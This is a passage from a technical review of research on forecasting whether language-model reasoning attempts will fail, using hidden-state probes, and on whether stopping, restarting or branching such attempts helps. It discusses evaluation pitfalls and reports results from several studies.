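For Gemma, the baseline already ranked all 16 attempts perfectly, so extra signals could only help on Ministral's 17 attempts, where the AUROC rose from 0.69 to 0.76. In a second test, predicting whether a model could usually solve the problem within 4,096 tokens, the AUROC fell from 0.875 to 0.785. Bulut also tried windows from 128 to 2,048 tokens and found no clear gain, but none of those tests had more than 34 attempts.

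The within-question result is much better evidence than this test because it used 5,632 attempts. It rules out a large average effect for that probe on those problems, but only in the first 512 tokens. A signal might still appear after several thousand tokens, in a larger model, or when a trace reaches a candidate answer. Bulut predicts that probes at candidate answers will also look much weaker when tested within questions, but hasn't tested this.

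### Some early signals do distinguish attempts

Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, found an early within-question signal in Ouro-RLTT, a looped model with 2.6 billion parameters that passes each token through the same 48 layers four times. For each question, the model had to use a few facts and rules to decide whether a statement was true, false or unknown. It attempted each question four times, with a limit of 448 tokens.

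The probe averaged the hidden states over the question and the first 48 tokens of the attempt, and the test excluded attempts that had already stated an answer. On the first set of questions, the probe's AUROC was 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the probabilities of the tokens written so far. But a forecast that used only the number of deductions a question needed and the length of its prompt reached 0.686.

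Kirin therefore generated 1,164 more questions and fixed the analysis in advance. The new baseline combined token probabilities with six facts about the question, including which option was correct. It scored 0.681, about the same as the hidden states' 0.683. Combining the two gave 0.734, but the interval for the gain narrowly included zero. This result depended on an arbitrary choice of how to divide the questions for training, and the interval excluded zero in 16 of 31 equally valid divisions.

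The within-question comparison was clearer. In 73 pairs of attempts, the probe gave the correct attempt the higher score 74% of the time (interval 64% to 83%), compared with 52% for the baseline. Difficulty can't explain this result because both attempts in each pair were at the same question.

Two further tests did not establish the same effect elsewhere. The table compares them with the rebuilt four-token probe.

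| Test | Tokens of the attempt read | Pooled AUROC | Within-question AUROC | 95% interval, within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulut, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, MATH | 4 | 0.849 | 0.496 | 0.466–0.527 |
| Kirin, Ouro-RLTT, logic | 48 | 0.683 | 0.740 | 0.636–0.831 |
| Kirin, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, logic | 32 | 0.653 | 0.57 | 0.462–0.673 |
| Kirin, Ouro-RLTT, GSM8K | 96 | 0.632 | 0.53 | 0.450–0.613 |

The probe with the highest pooled AUROC had the lowest within-question score, so choosing a forecast by pooled AUROC would have selected one that could not distinguish between attempts at the same question.

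The successful logic probe also had no clear advantage over programs that read only the text. A simple classifier that counted words and fragments ranked 75% of the same 73 pairs correctly, and DeBERTa, a language model that Kirin trained for the task, ranked 72% correctly. The hidden states are therefore one source of this information, but a forecaster with only the trace could have done about as well.

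Much of the signal seems to reflect attempts that rush to an answer. In 185 of the 237 available pairs Kirin examined, the wrong attempt was the first to state its answer. The probe ranked 76% of those pairs correctly, but only 52% of the other 52 pairs. In two of Bulut's three exceptional problems, the failures were also unusually short. Wrong attempts in mathematics tend to run longer instead. Rushing would be a more useful early warning because it shows up before the model has generated many tokens.

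The probe's only advantage was that its forecast was available before all four attempts had finished. After that, it added nothing measurable to a baseline that included the attempts' lengths, their token probabilities, and how many of them agreed on an answer.

### Evidence from finished attempts

Yuan and colleagues also compared right and wrong attempts at the same problems, but with a probe that reads the end of the trace. They generated five attempts at each of 50 problems. Depending on the model, 13 to 24 of these problems had both right and wrong attempts.

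| Model | Average error score, right attempts | Average error score, wrong attempts | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.278 | 0.481 | 0.55 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.154 | 0.391 | 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.454 | 0.502 | 0.13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.363 | 0.561 | 0.69 |

If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, these differences correspond to AUROCs of about 0.54 to 0.69. The paper's text gives a range of 0.55 to 0.83 standard deviations, which doesn't match its table. Difficulty may also still affect the averages, because a problem with four failures contributes more to the group of wrong answers than a problem with one.

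Three of the four models still show a moderate difference, so the finished trace probably contains some information about the attempt. This is much less surprising than a successful early forecast would be, because the hidden state at the end can reflect the answer the model has just given. Yuan and colleagues did not run the same comparison for their first-step probe, and the only reasoning model they tested showed no effect even at the end.

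Subhnil and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, trace length, problem source and the form of the answer instead of comparing attempts at one question. The adjustment lowered their probe's AUROC at the final step from about 0.81 to about 0.73 for both models.

Adjusting for a question's official difficulty level leaves much of the signal, but it can't completely remove the effect of difficulty, because a question may be harder for the model than its level suggests. Only comparing attempts by the same model at the same question holds difficulty fixed.

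### Unfinished attempts that count as wrong

A low token limit can make a forecast look better because slow attempts are counted as failures. Kirin's first GSM8K test of Ouro-RLTT used a limit of 224 tokens. In a later check on 600 other problems, 60.6% of the answers counted as correct at that limit. With a limit of 448 tokens, the model was right in 94.2% of the attempts that gave a readable answer. The original rules would have labelled 747 of the 2,400 attempts at the higher limit as wrong when their answers were right.

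If attempts cut off at the length limit are labeled wrong, a probe trained on those labels partly learns to predict which attempts will be long. Signs of this problem are many "wrong" attempts that end exactly at the limit, or accuracy that jumps when the limit is raised.

Excluding unfinished attempts solves only part of the problem, because someone watching a live attempt can't know whether it will produce an answer. In Kirin's logic tests, about a quarter of the attempts never gave a readable answer. The AUROCs above leave these out, so they measure only how well the probe predicts correctness when an attempt does produce an answer. The hidden states also predicted which attempts would give no readable answer, with an AUROC of 0.713 in an early test. A study should therefore report separately how well it predicts whether an attempt will finish and whether a finished answer will be right.

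### Answers that are already in the text

A probe may read an answer already in the text instead of forecasting it. Earlier versions of Kirin's paper cut each logic attempt just before the line labelled "FINAL ANSWER" and described the test as strictly pre-answer. A later check found that 56% of the readable attempts had stated the correct conclusion before that line, so the probe was often checking an answer it had been given.

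The GSM8K test had a less obvious problem. To keep the answer out of the text, Kirin stopped reading at the first appearance of the correct number. Attempts that never reached it were not cut short this way, so where the text ended depended partly on whether the attempt was right. Three measures of length alone predicted whether an attempt was right with an AUROC of 0.687.

Reading about 20 of the prefixes is a good way to catch stated answers. A rule that uses the correct answer to decide where to cut is a warning sign, even if the prefixes appear to contain no answers. The safest test cuts every attempt after the same number of tokens, then removes those that already state an answer. Kirin's improved test did this, although its search for stated answers missed 15 in the first set that were in an unexpected format. Removing those 15 hardly changed the result.

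### Training data, baselines and changing samples

Splitting attempts at one question across the training and test data can change a study's conclusion. Subhnil and colleagues measured how much more often the 4B model's probe missed traces lost partway than near misses, after adjusting for length and difficulty. They decided in advance to count only a difference above 0.08. The difference was 0.037 when they kept all attempts at a question in the same set and 0.085 when they allowed them to be split.

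Baseline features can also have almost no effect when they are added to a larger model. In Kirin's first tests, the "combined" forecast was supposed to use both the hidden states and simpler features such as length. But compressing 24,576 hidden-state numbers together with a few simple features left the simple features with almost no weight, so the combined AUROC was identical to the hidden-state AUROC to three decimal places. Kirin corrected this by compressing only the hidden states.

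Comparisons between early and late positions have a different problem, because attempts that finish early drop out of the later measurements. Suppose half the attempts are at easy questions, which the model solves 90% of the time, and half are at hard ones, which it solves 20% of the time. A forecaster that uses only the question has an AUROC of about 0.85. If all the easy attempts finish by token 500, its AUROC on the remaining attempts is 0.5. A graph of AUROC by position would show this drop even though the forecaster had not changed.

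David's sample shrank from 1,500 attempts at the fourth token to 566 at the last position, and the paper attributes the decline in its probe's performance to the shrinking sample. In Bulut's tests with different windows, the number of attempts fell from 34 at 128 tokens to 13 at 2,048. Counting the attempts at each position exposes this problem. Using only the attempts that reach the last position makes the comparison between positions fair, but the result then applies only to long attempts.

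### How to judge a published forecast

1. **Count the attempts per question.** If there is only one, the pooled AUROC can't show that the forecast distinguishes attempts. If there are several, find out how many questions have both right and wrong attempts, because the others contribute nothing. Kirin's plan for the second Ouro model required at least 60 such questions.
2. **Use the within-question AUROC if there is one.** The interval should come from resampling whole questions, since attempts at the same question are not independent. An interval that includes 0.5 leaves the matter open.
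3. **Otherwise, look for a baseline that sees only the question.** The model's success rate on other attempts at it is the best choice, followed by a probe on the hidden state at the end of the prompt. Human difficulty levels are weaker, because they often disagree with what the model finds hard.
4. **Compare the forecast with cheaper signals at the same point.** Token probabilities and a trained text reader should see the same prefix. The number of tokens so far should be in the comparison too, unless every attempt is cut at the same length.
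5. **Check the labels and the cut.** Find out how many failures hit the token limit, how many attempts gave no readable answer, and whether the text already contained an answer.
6. **Check which attempts are being compared.** All attempts at a question should be on the same side of the split between training and test data. Results at different positions should use the same attempts.
7. **Ask how many failures the forecast catches at the number of alarms someone can act on.** Gulati and Wunder prove that AUROC is tied to the share of errors caught, averaged over every possible amount of checking. With an error rate of 20% and an AUROC of 0.8, that average is 74%. But a reviewer who can check only 5% of the answers can catch at most a quarter of the errors, however good the forecast is.

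## Acting on a forecast: stopping, restarting, branching or continuing

Forecasting that a reasoning attempt will fail is useful only if another action would be better than letting it finish. The software could stop the attempt, restart it from an earlier point, or try several continuations of the current step. The best choice depends on how often forecasts of failure are correct, how harmful each kind of mistake is, and why the attempt is failing.

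### What an alarm is worth

Suppose a monitor flags 70% of failing attempts and 20% of successful ones. The table shows the results for 1,000 attempts at two failure rates.

| Attempts that fail | Failures caught | Good attempts flagged | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70 | 180 | 28% |
| 60% | 420 | 80 | 84% |

If the developer stops every flagged attempt, they lose 180 right answers to avoid 70 wrong ones in the first case, and lose 80 to avoid 420 in the second. The same monitor could therefore be harmful on grade-school problems and useful on olympiad ones.

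A false alarm stops an attempt that would have succeeded, and a miss lets a failing attempt run. When 10% of attempts fail, acting on the alarms is worthwhile only if a miss does at least 2.6 times as much harm as a false alarm. When 60% fail, it is worthwhile even if a miss does only a fifth as much harm.

A calibrated forecast p of the chance of success makes it possible to decide attempt by attempt. Stopping costs pF on average and continuing costs (1 − p)M, so it is better to stop when

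p < M / (M + F)

The threshold is 0.8 if a wrong answer does four times as much harm as losing a right one. It falls to 0.1 if a wrong answer only wastes computing time worth a ninth as much as a right answer.

In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) express the same rule in terms of the value of stopping. A right answer is worth 1, a wrong one is worth 0, and stopping is worth r, the value of passing the question to a person or a stronger model. The software stops an attempt once its estimated chance of success falls below r. They prove that if the estimates are exact, this rule does at least as well on average as letting every attempt finish.

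The rule can still stop too early, because it compares stopping now only with running to the end. Suppose an attempt has a 25% chance of success, r is 0.3, and the next step will show for certain whether the attempt is right. The rule would stop now, which is worth 0.3. Taking the next step and then deciding whether to stop is worth 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.475, minus a small penalty for the extra tokens.

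### Alarms with a guarantee

Few signals stay calibrated on new kinds of questions, so some methods instead limit the share of good attempts that the monitor may stop. Setting this limit separately for each check doesn't work, because false alarms accumulate. A monitor that checks each attempt 20 times, with an independent 5% chance of a false alarm each time, will stop 64% of good attempts.

Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, solve this by looking at the worst moment of each successful attempt:

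1. Collect attempts with known outcomes, and score every step with an existing checker, such as a process reward model.
2. Use some of these attempts to train a simple classifier that estimates the chance of success, g, from the scores so far. Convert it into a ratio, (1 − g)/g × s/(1 − s), where s is the overall success rate.
3. Take the successful attempts among the rest and record the highest ratio each one reached.
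4. Set the alarm level high enough that only a small share of successful attempts would ever reach it, with a margin for the limited sample.

The ratio measures how much more likely the scores are in failing attempts than in successful ones. If 57% of attempts succeed and the classifier gives this one a 20% chance, the ratio is (80/20) × (57/43), or about 5.3. Because the alarm level is based on each attempt's highest ratio, the limit on false alarms holds however many steps the attempt takes. With the paper's settings, a 5% limit requires at least 116 successful attempts in the third step.

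The guarantee doesn't cover misses, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy it. The guarantee also holds only on average across questions. If 90% of successes are on easy questions and the monitor flags 2% of those, it can flag 30% of the successes on hard questions and still meet a 5% limit.

The savings were modest. On MATH, Sadhuka and colleagues report that token use fell by 16%, but accuracy fell from 57% to 49%. Skipping a random 16% of the questions would save about as many tokens and leave accuracy at about 48%. The other monitors they tested did worse, needing more than 98% of the tokens to reach comparable accuracy.

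A guarantee can also fail when the questions change. *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also sets thresholds from the highest score in each trace, but to stop models on questions that lack the information needed for an answer. With its threshold set on GSM8K problems, a probe of Qwen3-14B's hidden states wrongly stopped 6% of answerable questions on a similar test and about 40% on two less similar ones. A threshold based on phrases such as "impossible to determine" wrongly stopped only about 6% on those two tests. But such phrases are specific to missing information, so a monitor for ordinary reasoning errors may not be as stable.

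Other methods offer different guarantees. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (2026) distinguishes Learn-then-Test, which keeps the risk below a target with a stated confidence, from conformal risk control, which limits only the expected risk. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) presents a method that needs no labelled attempts, but its guarantee depends on assumptions about how the signal behaves when stopping would be a mistake. *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) presents a test for when repeated attempts have established the model's most common answer. The test quickly certifies a wrong answer if the model is confidently wrong.

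The definition of a wrongful stop also matters. *Conformal Thinking* (Wang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) ends an attempt if the model's confidence rises above an upper threshold or falls below a lower one that increases during the attempt. It measures the harm of giving up as the share of the remaining steps at which the model would have had the right answer. If the method gives up at step 6 of 10 and the answers at steps 6 to 10 would have been wrong, wrong, right, right and right, the loss is 0.6. If they would have been right four times and then wrong, the loss is 0.8, even though the final answer would have been wrong.

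### What stopping saves and what it loses

Davidov and colleagues tested their rule with a small neural network that reads the hidden states at every token. The table converts their percentages into counts for 1,000 attempts. The researchers stopped 10% of attempts on GSM8K and 90% on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems.

| Model and questions | Right if none are stopped | Attempts kept | Right among those kept | Right answers lost |
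|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini, GSM8K | 870 | 900 | 828 | 42 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GSM8K | 880 | 900 | 828 | 52 |
| Phi-3-mini, OlympiadBench | 160 | 100 | 64 | 96 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, OlympiadBench | 430 | 100 | 91 | 339 |

On GSM8K, about half the stopped attempts would have been right. On OlympiadBench, the remaining answers were much more reliable, but stopping also discarded nearly four-fifths of Qwen's right answers. That trade-off makes sense only if a person or a better model takes over the stopped questions.

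The rule used more than the difficulty of the question. When a probe was used to choose which OlympiadBench questions to skip before the model wrote anything, 34% of Phi-3's remaining answers were right, compared with 64% for the rule that monitored the whole attempt. On average, the rule stopped attempts in the first half of the solution. But neither model writes long reasoning traces, so the savings on a trace of 20,000 tokens could be very different.

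Some monitors also lose part of their savings because they repeatedly ask the model for a provisional answer, which uses extra tokens. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* includes those tokens in its count.

Asking a model to stop reasoning and answer doesn't always work either. Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, inserted the marker that normally ends a model's reasoning at points where the model seemed ready to answer. With one of the two stopping methods they tested, QwQ-32B kept reasoning and later wrote a second end marker in 34% of attempts. For Qwen3-14B and a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the rate was below 3% with either method. When a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model kept reasoning in this way on AIME problems, it typically wrote another 2,000 to 4,700 tokens before the second marker. This is a problem only if the developer still wants an answer,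 since the software can end a hopeless attempt.

### Restarting before the mistake

A restart can keep the good part of a trace if the software can identify where to cut. Chen and colleagues, who described thinking traps, built TAAR (Trap-Aware Adaptive Restart) to choose where to cut and how different the new attempt should be. They trained a separate 4-billion-parameter model to read the trace so far and predict the step where the trap begins and the escape probability, which is the chance that the reasoning model will recover if it continues from a point after that step. The training labels for the escape probability came from 36 continuations per trace.

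The escape probability determines what TAAR does:

- At 0.6 or more, it leaves the attempt alone.
- Between 0.1 and 0.6, it cuts just before the trap and samples a new continuation with the usual settings.
- At 0.1 or less, it makes the same cut but raises the temperature to 1.0 or adds a request to rethink the problem from scratch.

The table shows average accuracy on five sets of competition mathematics and science questions.

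| Model | Average of four attempts | Best of four, chosen by a process reward model | TAAR | Extra tokens used by TAAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 48.9% | 50.0% | 50.6% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-8B | 64.5% | 66.0% | 69.1% | 29% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67.0% | 66.6% | 68.5% | 39% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 80.6% | 80.3% | 79.2% | 20% |

Only the 8B model improved much. The largest model got slightly worse, perhaps because many of its traces were nearly correct and restarting discarded correct reasoning. TAAR also used more tokens than the four plain attempts, and the comparison leaves out a majority vote among those attempts, which would have been a stronger baseline.

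For GPT-OSS-20B, deciding whether to restart mattered more than finding the exact step to restart from. On four of the five benchmarks, the model averaged 71.5% without restarts. Restarting at every detected trap lowered this to 69.1%, while TAAR, which restarted at only some of them, reached 73.9%. Cutting at a fixed quarter, half or three-quarters of the trace gave 72.6% to 73.1%, so predicting the position added about one point.

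The training data may make false alarms more likely. The researchers removed all traces that the judge had labelled as inescapably trapped but that reached the right answer. Some of these may have contained harmless mistakes, which TAAR would need to learn to ignore.

### Branching at an uncertain step

GUARD, proposed in *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, uses token entropy to decide when to branch, so it doesn't need a trained predictor. If the entropy of a new step's first token is above the 90th percentile of all earlier token entropies in the trace, GUARD generates three continuations of 200 tokens each. One continues normally, one begins with "Wait," and one begins with "Let me reconsider:". GUARD keeps the continuation with the lowest average entropy.

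Once the model has used 80% of its 10,000-token budget, GUARD also replaces the next "Wait" with the marker that ends the reasoning.

The table shows average accuracy on eight benchmarks, with average token use in brackets. Best-of-N generates several full attempts and selects one. In Reflexion, the model revises its answer using outside feedback on whether that answer was right.

| Model | Unaided | Best-of-N | Reflexion | GUARD |
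|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 36.2% (6,600) | 42.6% (24,400) | 43.8% (9,800) | 45.0% (7,300) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 51.3% (6,000) | 53.4% (21,800) | 58.2% (8,600) | 59.8% (6,700) |
| QwQ-32B | 61.8% (6,600) | 63.1% (21,800) | 68.9% (9,300) | 71.3% (7,500) |

Gains of 8 to 10 points for about 12% more tokens are impressive, but much of the benefit seems to come from making the model answer before its tokens run out, more than from using entropy to find errors. Without the late limit, the 7B model's accuracy fell to 53.0%, only 1.7 points above the unaided model.

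The settings also favoured GUARD. The researchers used a temperature of zero, at which Pipis and colleagues found that models of this family often loop, and inserting "Wait" or "Let me reconsider" may break a loop. A fairer test would use the recommended temperature and a larger token budget. GUARD also helped a non-reasoning model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, raising its average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 19.6% to 26.7%.

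Choosing the continuation with the lowest entropy is risky because this rule may select a confident wrong step, or one with more algebra, over a continuation that re-examines the method.

### Whether restarting beats continuing

Bulut compared restarting with continuing at equal total token counts, using Gemma-4 E4B and Ministral-3 3B on 89 MATH problems. Bulut cut traces at points between 16 and 8,192 tokens and allowed each continuation up to 1,024 more reasoning tokens. For a 3,072-token prefix, the fair comparison was therefore a fresh attempt with 4,096 tokens.

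The closest comparison covers 13 problems for Ministral-3. On the nine problems where total tokens matched exactly, continuing the model's own prefix always did better than starting afresh, with a median lead of 31 percentage points. On the other four, where the match was only approximate, continuing did better on two and tied on two. A fresh attempt with 8,192 tokens still succeeded at least 75% of the time on 11 of the 13 problems, so the prefix mostly saved tokens.

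The comparison included these 13 problems because continuations from late in the trace usually succeeded, so it isn't surprising that keeping the prefix worked better. The result applies to attempts that were going well and doesn't show that a model should continue after an alarm. When the prefix contains a thinking trap, Chen and colleagues' experiments support cutting it out.

It is fair to count the tokens already used when measuring the value of a prefix, but not when deciding what to do next. Suppose the current attempt has a 30% chance of success with 2,000 more tokens, and a fresh one has a 40% chance with 8,000. If someone can check the answer, it is better to finish the current attempt first, because it needs only a quarter as many tokens and a restart is still possible afterwards. If the current attempt's chance has fallen to 2%, restarting at once makes more sense.

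A larger token budget helped Ministral-3 far more than Gemma-4. Bulut tested each model on problems it could not solve almost immediately, raising the limit for fresh attempts from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens. Ministral-3 went from solving none of its problems to 79%, while Gemma-4 stayed at 10% to 12%.

The right response to an alarm depends on the kind of failure. Ministral-3 often needed only more tokens, so stopping it early would have lost answers it could have reached. More tokens didn't help Gemma-4, so its unsolved problems are better candidates for a stronger model, a suitable tool or a person. A forecast that gives only the chance of failure doesn't show which case applies. The developer can learn much about whether extra tokens will help by first running the model on sample questions at several token limits.

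### Why predicting a failure may not help repair it

Yuan and colleagues tried to use their hidden-state probe to raise accuracy in four ways. The table shows the main results.

| Intervention | Qwen2.5-3B, before → after | Qwen2.5-7B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Steering, best setting | 53% → 56% | 60% → 64% |
| Probe chooses from 12 attempts, compared with a random choice | 56% → 62% | 72% → 70% |
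| Model always retries | 60% → 57% | 70% → 67% |
| Model retries only answers known to be wrong | 60% → 61% | 70% → 71% |
| Patching, equal blend | 65% → 0% | 33% → 7% |

Steering removes the part of the hidden state that the probe associates with error. It helped slightly at best, and the strongest setting lowered the 3B model's accuracy to 47%. Patching mixes in hidden states from a correct attempt at the same problem. It mostly produced incoherent text, probably because those states didn't fit the words and earlier states in the new attempt. This is weak evidence about whether the error signal affects the model's reasoning, since such a crude change could also ruin a sound attempt.

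One variant of patching, which subtracts the error direction, raised the 7B model's accuracy from 33% to 47% but didn't improve the 3B model's. The percentages fit a sample of about 15 problems, so the 7B model would have solved only two more.

Selecting an answer with the probe also did worse than taking a majority vote. With 12 attempts per problem, the vote was right on 75% of the problems for both models, although at least one attempt was right on 88% for the 3B model and 91% for the 7B. The probe probably did poorly because much of its signal reflects question difficulty, which is the same for all 12 attempts, whereas a vote depends on how their answers differ.

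The retries are the clearest evidence that a better forecast wouldn't be enough. Even when the researchers retried only the attempts they knew were wrong, accuracy rose by one point, so a perfect forecast would have done no better with the same retry method. Knowing that an answer is wrong rules out that answer, but the model still has to find the right one with the same knowledge and methods that failed before.

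Yuan and colleagues compare the probe to a thermometer, which can detect a fever but can't cure it. A probe can learn any pattern that tends to accompany failure, including signs that a problem is unfamiliar. Removing those signs from the hidden state doesn't give the model the method it lacks.

The hidden states could still help. Yuan and colleagues didn't use the probe to decide where to cut a trace, and they didn't train a model to respond to its signal.
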